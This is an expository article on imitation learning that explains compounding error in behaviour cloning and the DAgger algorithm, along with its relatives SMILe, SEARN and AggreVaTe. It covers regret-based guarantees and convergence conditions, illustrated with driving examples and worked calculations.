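# DAgger and its successors: imitation learning that relabels the learner's own rollouts

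## How imitation errors build up, and the DAgger loop

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by copying a teacher. It suits tasks that people do more easily than they explain. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) gives the example of driving, which people can demonstrate but find hard to program by hand. The simplest version records the teacher at work and fits a predictor to the recording. This often fails because a small error leads the predictor into a situation that the recording does not cover, where it errs more.

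DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the standard remedy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). A partly trained system acts, a teacher gives the right action for each situation it reaches, and the system is retrained on those answers. The cycle then repeats. Researchers have since applied DAgger to robots and language models.

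### Why a copied driver drifts

A car that has to stay in its lane can illustrate the terms used here. Its *state* is its position across the lane, its heading and the shape of the road ahead. An *action* is a steering angle. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that maps observations to actions, so a human driver and a neural network that steers from camera images both count as policies. The *teacher* is whatever supplies the correct actions (a person, a planning program, a stronger model), and the *learner* is the policy in training. A *rollout* is one run of a policy, together with the record of the states it passed through. The *horizon*, T, is the number of steps in the task. Each step has a *cost* between 0 and 1, for example 1 when the car is out of its lane and 0 otherwise, and J(π) is the expected total cost of running π for T steps.

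The *visited state distribution*, d_π, is how often the policy π, when it drives, finds itself in each state, averaged over the T steps. A competent driver's distribution piles up near the middle of the lane. A bad driver's spreads onto the verge. Total cost depends on it directly:

J(π) = T × (average cost per step, over states drawn from d_π)

*Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning on the teacher's demonstrations, with no further queries. It picks the policy that disagrees least with the teacher, on average, over states drawn from d_teacher. Once the car drives itself, though, its states come from d_π. We would therefore prefer the policy that disagrees least with the teacher over the states it visits itself. That policy is hard to search for, because π is being evaluated and also determines the states on which it is evaluated. As Ross and colleagues point out, nobody can compute d_π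 for a complicated system, so we can only sample it by running π.

A driving program that steers one degree too far to the right changes its next camera image, which will show the road from slightly further right than the teacher ever saw it. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, mislabeling one photograph has no effect on the next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, built their analysis on this dependence of later inputs on the policy's earlier outputs. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, lists possible causes of the first mistake: a network too small to reproduce the teacher, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors, random variation in the environment, and demonstrators who themselves overshoot turns or hesitate. That mistake leads to states where further mistakes are more likely, so total error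 grows with time, which is called *compounding error*.

More demonstrations may not help. The draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, which includes a later version of Bagnell's text, describes a simple driving game in which a linear predictor drove off the road even after training on a very large set of demonstrations. A linear predictor was adequate for the task, and its error on held-out demonstrations was close to its training error, so it had not overfitted. Collecting data for every possible road image isn't feasible because there are too many, and the learner's policy class may contain no policy that gets them all right. (A problem is called *realizable* if the class contains the teacher's exact policy, an assumption the textbook describes as generally far too strict.) A more modest goal is a policy that does well on the states it will actually encounter.

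People who built driving systems encountered these problems early. ALVINN, a small neural network, drove the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University, at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus. Pomerleau, in *ALVINN* (1988), trained it on 1,200 simulated road images. He hoped to train it next on real images while a person drove, but warned that the training would need examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving. His follow-up, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), used software to create these examples. The software shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of a quarter of a metre, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to suit each shifted position. After about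 five minutes of training on a person's driving, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour.

Pomerleau's shifted images work because simple geometry gives the correct steering for a van that is half a metre off centre. But the designer has to guess which mistakes the network will make, and the shifted images cover only sideways displacement. For many tasks, no formula gives the right action in a state the teacher never entered. DAgger instead lets the learner act and make its own mistakes, then has the teacher supply the correct actions.

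### How fast the cost grows

Suppose the car makes T = 100 steering decisions and the learner has a 0.001 chance of a mistake at each one. About 90% of runs contain no mistakes. How badly the other runs go depends on what happens after the first mistake.

In the worst case, the first mistake puts the car in a ditch, and that step and every later one cost 1. The chance that the car is in the ditch at step t is 1 − 0.999^t, which adds up over the 100 steps to an expected cost of about 4.9 per run. The expected cost is much lower if each mistake costs only two steps before the car is back in lane and doesn't make later mistakes more likely. The learner then makes an average of 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes per run, for an expected cost of 0.2.

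The gap widens with the length of the drive. When the drive doubles from 200 to 400 steps, the cost in the ditch case nearly quadruples, from 18.8 to 70.5, while the cost in the recoverable case doubles, from 0.4 to 0.8.

The general bounds have the same shape. Let ε be the learner's average chance of disagreeing with the teacher, *measured on the teacher's states*, which is the number that behaviour cloning makes small. Then

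J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the learner is in states that the teacher would have visited, so the chance of any mistake during the run is at most Tε. A mistake can add at most T to the total cost, which gives the bound of T²ε. For the car, this comes to 10, about twice the 4.9 above, because the bound counts every mistake as though it happened at the first step. In the worst case, though, the cost does grow as T²ε, and Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem in which this happens. Ross and colleagues also cite an example from Matti Kääriäinen, in which a program learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item but has to use its own previous prediction at test time. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 items, his formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, whereas multiplying the two numbers gives 0.1.

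The better bound needs a further quantity. The *recovery cost*, μ, is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. To define it exactly, let Q_t(s, a) be the expected cost from step t to the end when the car is in state s, takes action a, and has the teacher at the wheel from then on. Then μ is the smallest number for which

Q_t(s, a) − Q_t(s, teacher's action) ≤ μ

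at every step t, for every action a and every state s that the learner can reach. On a wide, dry road μ is small: a skilled driver corrects a bad turn of the wheel within a few steps. On a cliff road μ may be close to T. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (2021), use driving as their example of a task in which experts often can recover from a local mistake.

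Now let ε be the learner's chance of disagreeing with the teacher *measured on the learner's own visited states*. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + μTε

since the learner makes Tε mistakes on average and each adds at most μ. With μ = 2 this is the 0.2 of the example. If μ is as large as T, the two bounds coincide and the improvement is gone.

The two formulas use ε for different error rates, one measured on the teacher's states and the other on the learner's own. A small recovery cost μ means that the *teacher* could recover quickly from a mistake, but the learner may be unable to. For example, any person might be able to straighten out a car in two steps (μ = 2), while a cloned policy that has never seen the road from the edge of the lane steers wrongly at every step once it gets there. If the policy's error rate on the teacher's states is 0.001, it still loses 4.9 steps per run, the same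 as in the ditch example. Its error rate on its own states is 0.049, forty-nine times what a test on held-out demonstrations would show. Rajaraman and colleagues proved more generally that, with demonstrations alone, quadratic growth is unavoidable in some problems with a small recovery cost. The bound μTε becomes useful once some procedure has made the learner accurate on the states it actually visits.

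The draft textbook suggests treating T as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can continue to have consequences. An hour's drive contains thousands of steering decisions, but if the effects of every error disappear within ten seconds, the relevant T is the number of decisions made in ten seconds.

### The DAgger loop

One way to try to fix a mismatch between training states and running states is to make them the same by construction. Ross and Bagnell first did this by training a separate policy for every time step. The policy for step 2 learns from what the teacher does in the states that the first policy reaches, the policy for step 3 learns from what the teacher does in the states reached after the first two have acted, and so on. Each policy then runs on the same distribution of states it was trained on, and later policies learn to correct the errors of earlier ones. But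 a task with T steps needs T policies, which must be trained in order and can't be used until the last is ready, so the method is impractical for something like a long drive.

DAgger trains a single policy over and over:

```
D ← empty dataset
π₁ ← any policy the learner can represent
for i = 1 to N:
    drive several rollouts of T steps; at each step
        with probability βᵢ      execute the teacher's action
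        with probability 1 − βᵢ  execute the action of πᵢ
    Dᵢ ← every state visited, each paired with the teacher's action there
    D  ← D together with Dᵢ
    πᵢ₊₁ ← policy fitted to all of D by supervised learning
return whichever πᵢ does best on validation
```

Suppose the teacher drives the car in the first round, so the data show the road from the middle of the lane. The policy fitted to those data drives in round two, drifts right on a long bend and runs along the verge for a while. The teacher labels each image from that stretch with the steering angle that would have brought the car back. After retraining, the car turns back before it reaches the verge, but it turns too hard and crosses the centre line. The data don't yet cover those states either, so the teacher labels them in round three.

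In the mixture of teacher and learner, a random draw at each step decides which of them acts. The formula looks like a weighted average of their two actions, but Santana warns against reading it that way. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, show in another setting how averaging can fail. If the policy would pass an obstacle on the left and the teacher would pass it on the right, the average of the two goes straight into the obstacle.

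The teacher labels every state in the rollout, whether the teacher or the learner is steering. When the learner is steering, the teacher's angle is added to the dataset but has no effect on the car. This *relabelling*, attaching the teacher's action to a state that the learner reached, distinguishes DAgger from collecting more demonstrations. If the loop kept labels only from the steps on which the teacher was driving, later rounds would add almost nothing, because by then the teacher hardly drives. Relabelling also requires a teacher who can name one correct action in any state, including states that a good driver would never reach. A planning program can usually do that, but a person has to turn a wheel that mostly has no effect on the car, and Wang and Kantor consider such a system unintuitive for a human to control. Many robotics projects therefore let the person decide when to take and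 return control, which improves the labels but shifts the states away from those the policy would have reached alone.

Ross and colleagues typically set β to 1 in the first round, so that the teacher chooses every action and no starting policy is needed. The first round is then plain behaviour cloning. In the next few rounds the learner is still poor and may reach states that no later policy will visit, where labels are largely wasted. Some help from the teacher keeps the rollouts relevant and, Santana adds, makes them safer. But a rollout that includes the teacher's actions is not a sample of the learner's own behaviour. Even at β = 0.05, only about 6 rollouts in 1,000 would get through 100 steps without an action from the teacher. The theory therefore requires the average of β over all rounds to go to zero. Halving β each round satisfies this, as does setting it to 1 in the first round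 and 0 afterwards, which Ross and colleagues found often works best in practice.

Aggregation, which pools each round's data with all earlier data, protects against forgetting. A policy fitted only to the latest round might learn to recover from the edge of the road but forget how to take ordinary bends, and then have to relearn them in the next round. Pomerleau had foreseen a similar risk in training the van's network while a person drove. A long straight stretch would produce many near-identical images, and the network could forget what it had learned about curves. He therefore kept a buffer of 200 road scenes and replaced only 15 at a time. DAgger keeps all its data, so each round changes a smaller fraction of the dataset than the one before, which tends to steady the policy. However, the dataset also accumulates states that only bad early policies visited, and the learner has to keep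 fitting those too.

The algorithm's last line returns the best policy on validation because Ross and colleagues proved their guarantee for some policy in the sequence, not necessarily the last. The best policy is the one with the lowest loss on the states it visits itself, so a proper comparison requires fresh rollouts and fresh labels for each candidate. Validating on held-out demonstrations would bring back the mismatch between the expert's states and the learner's that DAgger is meant to remove. According to the draft textbook, people often keep the last policy in practice, and this is usually good enough.

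### Where the loop is supposed to settle

Training on new labels changes the policy, which then visits different states that need labels of their own. The hope is that after enough rounds the policy stops changing much, so that the states in its training data are the states it visits, and low training error means good driving. Wang and Kantor write that DAgger "at convergence" collects recovery actions in the parts of the state space that the policy would visit. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) similarly describes DAgger as reducing the mismatch between training states and the states a policy brings about at test time, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models that perform multi-step tasks.

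DAgger's pseudocode does not guarantee that the policies converge. At round N, the dataset mixes states visited by all N driving policies. It resembles the current policy's own state distribution only if recent policies have visited similar states and outweigh the early ones in the data. The original guarantee is only that the sequence contains a good policy, which can be true even if the sequence never converges. This guarantee relies on *no-regret learning*, a kind of online learning whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. It also assumes that some single policy fits the pooled data well. If none does, the bound still holds, but ε is large.

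Mathematical work since 2011 has tried to close both gaps and has examined whether plain demonstrations, used well, are as weak as the T²ε bound suggests. The answer seems to depend on the kind of action. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding error as fairly benign when states and actions are discrete, but potentially exponential in continuous control, where an action is a force or an angle.

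Experiments in simulators can directly measure how error grows with the horizon, since rollouts are easy to generate and a program can serve as the teacher. In one such test, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found strong dependence on the horizon for behaviour cloning and weaker dependence for DAgger, which it attributes to recoverability. The paper also suggests that cloning may suffer mainly because the learner's policy class cannot represent the teacher, and less because demonstrations are scarce. If so, realizability matters more than the simple bounds imply.

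Evidence about human teachers and working robots is harder to find, and it concerns a different part of the claim, which is whether anyone can supply the labels the algorithm needs. Wang and Kantor, for example, criticize the burden that DAgger-style methods put on people, but to make their experiments reproducible they replace the person with a planning program that has privileged information from the simulator. Language models largely avoid the labelling problem because the states they visit are stretches of text the learner has written, and a stronger model can label any of them with some extra computation.

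## Proof that one of the trained policies is good

Each round of DAgger trains a policy on states that earlier policies visited. When the new policy runs, its own actions determine which states it visits, and ordinary supervised learning gives no guarantee about how well it does there. The 2011 proof uses a result from online learning to show only that, after enough rounds, at least one policy in the sequence does well on the states it visits itself. Earlier methods had similar guarantees, but most of them relied on changing the policy very slowly.

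### Forward training, SMILe and SEARN

Forward training uses a separate policy for every time step. It has the simplest guarantee because each policy's training loss is also its loss when it runs, but it is impractical for long tasks.

In the same 2010 paper, Ross and Bagnell proposed a second method, SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), which also suits long or open-ended tasks. At the start the teacher chooses every action. Round n trains a new policy to copy the teacher on the states that the current mixture of policies visits, and then transfers a small probability, α(1 − α)^(n−1), from the teacher to the new policy. A random draw at every step decides which member of the mixture acts. After n rounds the teacher acts with probability (1 − α)^n. The user can stop at any time by dropping the teacher and rescaling the other probabilities.

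Because each round moves so little probability, the visited states hardly change from one round to the next. But the guarantee needs α of order 1/T² and about T² log T rounds. For a car that makes 100 steering decisions, that is about 46,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. Ross and colleagues also objected that some policies in the mixture are worse than others, and that randomly switching between them may make the controller unstable.

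SMILe resembles SEARN, a language-processing algorithm that Daumé, Langford and Marcu described in *Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009). SEARN treats tasks such as labelling the parts of speech in a sentence as a series of decisions, each of which can depend on the labels already chosen. It starts with a policy that has access to the correct labels of the training data. In each round, it runs the current policy and tries every possible action at every state, letting the current policy finish the sequence each time to measure the resulting loss. It then trains a classifier on these losses. The next policy uses the new classifier for each decision with a small probability w, and the old policy otherwise.

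The analysis explains why w has to be tiny. If the new classifier never acts during a sequence, nothing changes. If it acts once, the old policy handles everything afterwards, which is exactly the situation in which SEARN measured the costs. If it acts twice or more, those measurements no longer apply, and the proof assumes the largest possible loss, c_max. One round therefore adds at most

T × w × (the classifier's average loss) + ½ × w² × T² × c_max

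to the loss of the policy. The guarantee sets w to 1/T³ and runs 2T³ ln T rounds, or about 9.2 million when T is 100. Daumé and colleagues call these settings pessimistic, since they assume that the new classifier always disagrees with the old policy. In practice they chose w, and the time to stop, by checking performance on a separate set of data.

DAgger returns one deterministic policy instead of a mixture, and it puts no limit on how much the policy can change between rounds. Its proof therefore can't rely on consecutive rounds visiting similar states.

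### Regret and Follow-the-Leader

Online learning is the study of prediction in rounds. In round i the learner commits to a policy π_i. It then sees a loss function L_i, which gives a loss for every possible policy, and pays L_i(π_i). The loss functions may change arbitrarily between rounds, and in the worst case an adversary picks them. Nobody can promise a low loss under those conditions, so the usual measure is *regret*, which compares the learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight:

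γ_N = (average of L_i(π_i) over N rounds) − (lowest average of L_i(π) that any single π achieves over the same rounds)

A no-regret algorithm keeps γ_N below a limit that goes to zero as N grows.

*Follow-the-Leader*, perhaps the most obvious strategy, is to always play the policy with the lowest total loss so far. Ross and colleagues pointed out that DAgger does this when it fits the next policy to all its pooled data.

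Follow-the-Leader can perform badly, depending on the shape of the losses. Suppose a policy is a number x between −1 and 1, and the losses in successive rounds are ½x, −x, x, −x and so on. After the first round the leader is x = −1, which loses 1 in the second round. The leader is then x = +1, which loses 1 in the third. The learner keeps switching between −1 and +1 and loses 1 in every round after the first, while a fixed choice of x = 0 would have lost nothing. If the loss is instead the squared distance from x to a target that alternates between +1 and −1, the leader is the average of past targets, which soon settles near 0, the best fixed choice.

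The squared loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upward everywhere at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, give the resulting bound for Follow-the-Leader:

γ_N ≤ (G² / 2c) × (ln N + 1) / N

where G is the steepest slope of the loss and c its smallest curvature. If the first factor is 1, the bound is 0.20 after 20 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000.

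### From low regret to one good policy

To apply this to DAgger, Ross and colleagues had to say what the loss function is in each round. Suppose for now that the teacher only supplies labels and never drives. They set

L_i(π) = average of ℓ(s, π) over states s drawn from d_π_i

where ℓ(s, π) measures how far π departs from the teacher in state s. We can evaluate any policy π with this function, but the states always come from π_i, the policy that drove in round i.

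What the learner pays in round i is L_i(π_i), which is the loss of π_i *on its own visited states*. That is the quantity behaviour cloning leaves uncontrolled. Let ε_N be the lowest average loss that any single policy in the class could reach on the states of all N rounds together. By the definition of regret,

average over i of L_i(π_i) = ε_N + γ_N

The smallest of N numbers is never larger than their average, so at least one policy in the sequence has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on the states it visits. For example, if some policy could fit the pooled data with a loss of 0.01 and the average regret is 0.005, at least one of the trained policies has a loss of at most 0.015 on the states it visits.

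The proof doesn't show which round will produce a good policy. A policy that drives badly still contributes labels for the states where it went wrong. A no-regret learner can't keep producing policies that fit the old data but fail on the next batch when a single policy could have fitted all the batches, so the policies can't all drive badly.

If the teacher also drives, with probability β at each step, the states in round i no longer come from π_i alone. The learner drives the whole rollout with probability (1 − β)^T, and in that case the states are exactly its own. Otherwise they could be anything. Summing the absolute differences in probability over all states, the distance between the two distributions is at most

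2 × (1 − (1 − β)^T) ≤ 2Tβ

Two distributions can be at most 2 apart on this measure, so the lemma's bound is informative only when β is below 1/T, which is 0.01 in the 100-step drive. If β starts at 1 and halves each round, it drops below 0.01 in the eighth round. The penalties then add up to about 17/N for a loss between 0 and 1, so reducing this term to 0.01 takes about 1,700 rounds. If the teacher drives only in the first round, the penalty is 2/N and 200 rounds are enough.

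### From disagreement to cost

A low loss on the learner's own states means that it rarely departs from the teacher there. To turn this into a bound on cost, Ross and colleagues compare a series of hybrid drivers. Hybrid t lets the learner drive for the first t steps and the teacher for the rest. Hybrid 0 is the teacher alone and hybrid T is the learner alone, so

J(learner) − J(teacher) = sum over t from 1 to T of [J(hybrid t) − J(hybrid t − 1)]

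because all the terms in between cancel.

Hybrids t and t − 1 both follow the learner before step t and the teacher after it. At step t, one takes the learner's action and the other takes the teacher's. The difference between the hybrids is zero if these actions agree and, by definition, at most the recovery cost μ if they disagree. Each bracket is therefore at most μ times the probability of disagreement at step t in the states the learner reaches. The T brackets sum to at most μTε, where ε is the average of those probabilities.

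For this to work, ℓ has to be at least as large as the chance of disagreement. With the regret bound, the result for the best policy in the sequence is

J(best policy) ≤ J(teacher) + μTε_N + a constant

as long as N is large enough.

### How many rounds it takes

Regret adds a little to the loss at every step. For the total over T steps to stay constant, the extra loss per step must be about 1/T, or about 1/(μT) if each mistake can add μ to the total cost. Ross and colleagues show that, with unlimited rollouts in every round, this takes about T rounds for a bound on the loss and about μT rounds for a bound on the cost, up to logarithmic factors.

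Real training uses only m rollouts per round, so the measured loss differs from the true one by chance. For a loss between 0 and 1, this adds at most √(2 ln(1/δ) / (mN)) to the bound with probability at least 1 − δ. With a fixed number of rollouts per round, N must be of order T² ln(1/δ) for the loss and μ²T² ln(1/δ) for the cost. In the car example, with T = 100 and 95% confidence, reducing the sampling term to 0.01 takes about 60,000 rollouts. With μ = 2, the target is 0.005, which takes about 240,000. The paper suggests that a finer analysis using strong convexity could reduce the dependence on T from quadratic to nearly linear.

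These numbers are very large for anything that involves a physical car. The paper's own experiments ran for 20 rounds, so the proof doesn't explain how quickly DAgger works in practice, but it does show why more rounds should help and how the number needed grows with the length of the task.

### Losses that are not strongly convex

Squared error is strongly convex for a suitably regularised linear policy, but a deep network's loss is not even convex in its weights, so the regret bound for Follow-the-Leader does not apply to deep networks.

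Lavington, Vaswani and Schmidt (2022), in *Improved Policy Optimization for Online Imitation Learning*, bound regret without assuming convexity in the weights. They assume instead that the policy class contains the teacher, that each round's policy exactly minimizes the pooled loss, and that the measure of disagreement is bounded and has a unique minimum. Total regret then stays below a constant for any number of rounds N, so average regret falls as 1/N.

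The argument is similar to the one for forward training. After one round with unlimited rollouts, the new policy matches the teacher in every starting state. In the next round it takes the right first step and reaches the states the teacher would reach at step two, which the teacher then labels. Each round makes at least one more step correct, but a single policy handles all the steps instead of T separate policies.

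Lavington and colleagues consider neural networks expressive enough to contain the teacher. As they acknowledge, this expressiveness doesn't help if the learner lacks information the teacher has, and even a large network may not fit the teacher exactly. They built a small grid world in which the teacher's labels alternate between rounds and a linear policy can't fit them. Follow-the-Leader oscillates there, much like the number that jumps between −1 and 1. They fix this by penalizing moves far from previous parameters. If the losses are smooth and convex, total regret then grows no faster than √N, even when the policy class doesn't contain the teacher.

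Other no-regret methods can replace Follow-the-Leader. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) uses mirror descent, which limits how far the policy moves in each round, with cross-entropy as the loss. The average excess loss falls as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The paper then derives a performance bound that depends on the recovery cost and on how variable the teacher is. The proof again needs extra assumptions, which limit how far certain distributions can differ.

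With discrete actions, the natural loss is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one. This loss isn't convex, so programmers usually minimise a smooth convex substitute. In *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, Li and Zhang (2022) point out that when no policy in the class is perfect, the substitute can favour quite a different policy from the original loss. They also prove that, with the original loss, no learner that picks its policies from the class can guarantee low regret.

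A three-step drive shows how this can happen. The policy class contains only "always left" and "always right". The teacher first steers left, then steers against whichever way the car first went. "Always left" agrees with the teacher once and then disagrees twice, so its loss on its own states is 2/3. "Always right" disagrees all three times, but "always left" would have been correct every time on the states that "always right" visits. Whatever sequence of policies the learner picks, one of the two has an average loss of at most 1/2 on the pooled states. The learner's own loss is at least 2/3 in every round, so its average regret never falls below 1/6.

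Li and Zhang restore low regret by letting the learner draw a policy at random at every step, using weights it adjusts between rounds. The loss is then linear in the weights, and standard algorithms keep total regret of order √N. In the small example, an even mixture disagrees with the teacher half the time, for a loss of 1/2. Drawing one policy at the start and keeping it for the whole rollout would give a loss of 5/6. This method brings back the random mixtures that DAgger was designed to avoid. The car also still steers wrongly half the time, because low regret only means doing about as well as the best policy available.

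### Pooled data that no policy can fit

The bound is useful only if ε_N is small. Cheng and Boots spell out the hidden assumption that, whatever sequence of policies the loop produces, some single policy in the class does well on the combined states those policies visit.

They show with a two-step problem that this can fail even when the class contains an optimal policy. The system starts at 0, and the policy outputs the same number x at both steps. The state after the first step is 10x, and the cost is the squared difference between that state and the second output. The optimal choice is x = 0, which has zero cost. The teacher outputs the current state. If two rounds use x = 1 and x = −1, the pooled data contain the states 10 and −10, labeled 10 and −10. The best single output for these data is 0, and its average squared error at the second step is 100. The sequence of policies can even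 diverge in this problem.

### Mistakes the teacher can't undo

A large μ weakens the guarantee because it multiplies the final error and raises the number of rounds needed. More training can't lower μ, because it depends on the task and the teacher. In one favourable case that Ross and colleagues describe, the effect of the current state on later ones fades exponentially at rate r when the teacher drives, and μ is of order 1/(1 − e^(−r)). At r = 0.5 this is about 2.5, no matter how long the drive is.

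### Which policy to keep

The proof bounds the average loss over all rounds, and the last policy's loss may be far from that average. For example, ninety-nine perfect policies followed by one that is wrong everywhere have an average loss of 0.01. A policy picked at random from the sequence satisfies the same bound in expectation, and the best policy does at least as well. But Cheng and Boots note that finding the best policy takes extra data, either in every round or in one large comparison of all the stored policies at the end.

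Keeping the last policy avoids having to test every policy to find a good one. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) extends the guarantee to the last policy if the distribution of visited states converges, which doesn't always happen.

### AggreVaTe: labels that give the cost of each action

The same 2014 paper addresses a weakness in DAgger's labels, which is that every disagreement with the teacher counts as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a learner driving near a cliff. If it goes straight over the edge, the teacher can only answer "go straight", which is very easy to imitate, so a learner that minimises disagreement could settle on driving off the cliff.

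Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), asks how much each action would cost if the teacher then took over. For each rollout it picks a random step t and lets the current policy drive until then. It tries some action a, hands control to the teacher until the end, and records the total cost from step t onwards. This is an estimate of Q_t(s, a), the quantity that also defines μ. The algorithm pools these records over all rounds, as DAgger does with its labels, and trains the next policy to choose actions with a low cost. The loss in round i is

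L_i(π) = average of Q_t(s, π(s)) over random steps t and the states s that the driving policy of round i reaches at step t

One way to train on it is to fit a regression that predicts each action's cost, then choose the action with the lowest predicted cost.

Suppose the learner's camera can't tell a flat bend from a cliff bend, so it has to take the same action at both. It can go straight or turn left, and the pooled data contain eleven such bends:

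| Place | Times in the data | Teacher's action | Cost of going straight | Cost of turning left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat bend | 10 | straight | 0 | 1 |
| Cliff bend | 1 | left | 50 | 0 |

Going straight disagrees with the teacher once, while turning left disagrees ten times. DAgger uses action labels, so it would choose going straight and send the car over the cliff. Turning left is better under cost labels, because its ten small mistakes cost 10 in total and going straight costs 50.

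The guarantee follows from the same argument about hybrid drivers, but μ drops out because the loss already contains the actual price of each mistake. Leaving aside the penalty for rounds in which the teacher shares the driving,

J(best policy) ≤ J(teacher) + T × (ε_class + γ_N)

where ε_class is the smallest average amount by which any single policy's actions cost more than the cheapest available action. If the class contains a policy that improves on the teacher's choices, the learner may even end up better than the teacher, as Cheng and Boots point out. They also show that DAgger is a special case, in which the cost is simply the distance from the teacher's action.

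SEARN fits into the same framework, with a particular rule for updating its random mixture. It originally measured each action's cost by letting the current policy finish the sequence. In practice, people usually let the teacher finish it as a shortcut, and the analysis of AggreVaTe justified this shortcut theoretically.

Cost labels take many more rollouts to collect, though. A 100-step rollout produces 100 labels in DAgger but only one in AggreVaTe. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger until the policy is reasonable and then refining it with AggreVaTe. Cost labels are easier to collect in tasks such as labelling text, where a program can often compute the teacher's remaining cost quickly.

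A teacher who is much better than the learner can also mislead it. In another example, one road to the goal is short and narrow with a cliff on either side, and the other is long and safe. The teacher can drive the narrow road easily, so that road gets lower cost labels. If no policy in the learner's class can stay on the narrow road, the learner still takes it and eventually falls, although it could have driven the long one.

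For such cases, Ross and Bagnell propose starting from states that the teacher visits and letting the *learner* finish the drive, so that the costs reflect what the learner can do. The resulting policy is about as good as any policy in the class that visits nearly the same states as the teacher. Compared with a policy that visits different states, the bound is weaker by an amount that can grow as T².

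## Proofs about whether the visited states settle down

People who use DAgger usually keep the last policy, although the guarantee is only that some policy in the sequence performs well. The last policy has trained on the most data, which would be a good reason to prefer it if all the data came from one fixed distribution. In DAgger it is a safe choice only if the visited states stop changing much between rounds, and Cheng and Boots showed that they can keep changing indefinitely.

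### The stability constant

Let x stand for the parameters of a policy, and let F(y, x) be the average loss of policy x on the states that policy y visits. After n rounds, DAgger picks the x that minimises

F(x₁, x) + F(x₂, x) + … + F(x_n, x)

When the new policy runs, its loss is F(x, x).

Cheng and Boots compare two properties of F. The curvature, c, is the same constant as in the regret bound for Follow-the-Leader, and it measures how sharply the loss rises as x moves away from the best fit to a fixed set of states. The sensitivity, b, measures how strongly the loss responds to a change in the policy that drives. It is the smallest number for which

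|slope of F(y, x) − slope of F(z, x)| ≤ b × (distance between y and z)

for all policies x, y and z, where the slope describes how the loss changes with x. The *stability constant* is θ = b/c. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, give it a simple meaning: if the driving policy moves by some distance, the policy that best fits its states moves by at most θ times that distance. On a dry road, a slightly different steering rule produces nearly the same camera images, so θ should be small. On ice the same change could put the car somewhere else entirely.

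The two-step problem in which no policy could fit the pooled data also shows what θ does. If the state after the first step is θx instead of 10x, then F(y, x) = (θy − x)², the squared difference between the state and the policy's output. The best fit to the pooled labels is their average, which means that

x_(n+1) = θ × (average of x₁, …, x_n)

With θ = 10 and a start of 1, the first four policies are 1, 10, 55 and 220. The cost of running policy x is (θ − 1)²x², so it rises from 81 to about 3.9 million over these four rounds. With θ = 0.5, the policies shrink towards 0 so slowly that the hundredth is still about 0.057. In both cases the policy class contains a perfect policy, x = 0, which training on the teacher's own states would ideally find immediately. Cheng and Boots start away from 0 to imitate the effect of limited numerical precision, and the loop magnifies any such error when θ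 is 10.

Pooling the data affects how quickly the visited states settle down. The table compares DAgger with a loop that trains only on the latest round's data, and also includes a case where the state moves in the opposite direction to the policy.

| State after the first step | Training data | First five policies |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | all rounds | 1, 10, 55, 220, 715 |
| 10x | latest round | 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 |
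| 0.5x | all rounds | 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.313, 0.273 |
| 0.5x | latest round | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.063 |
| −2x | all rounds | 1, −2, 1, 0, 0 |
| −2x | latest round | 1, −2, 4, −8, 16 |

Old data slow both the divergence when θ is 10 and the convergence when θ is 0.5. In the last case, θ is 2 because it measures only the size of the response. DAgger still settles at the perfect policy in round four because its errors on either side of 0 cancel. A θ below 1 is therefore enough for convergence but not always necessary.

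### A bound for the last policy

For θ below 1, Cheng and Boots prove that the policies converge and that the last of N policies satisfies

F(x_N, x_N) ≤ ε_single + (θe^(1−θ)G)² / 2c × N^(−2(1−θ))

where G is the steepest slope of the loss, as before. The term ε_single is a loss that some policy in the class can achieve on the states of any *one* driving policy. This is easier to satisfy than the requirement behind the 2011 guarantee, where a single policy has to fit the states of all the rounds together. In the two-step problem ε_single is 0 for every θ, because x = θy fits the states of policy y exactly.

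The proof tracks S_n, the average distance between the latest policy and all earlier ones. The pooled loss after n rounds has n times the curvature of a single round's loss, so one more round can move the policy by at most θS_n/n. Adding this to the average gives

S_(n+1) ≤ (1 − (1 − θ)/n) × S_n

so the policies draw together whenever θ is below 1. The states they visit draw together too, and a policy fitted to the old states then does nearly as well as possible on its own.

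Convergence can be very slow when θ is close to 1. Cutting the second term of the bound to a tenth takes ten times as many rounds at θ = 0.5 but 100,000 times as many at θ = 0.9. A better proof can't improve this rate in general, since the two-step problem attains it.

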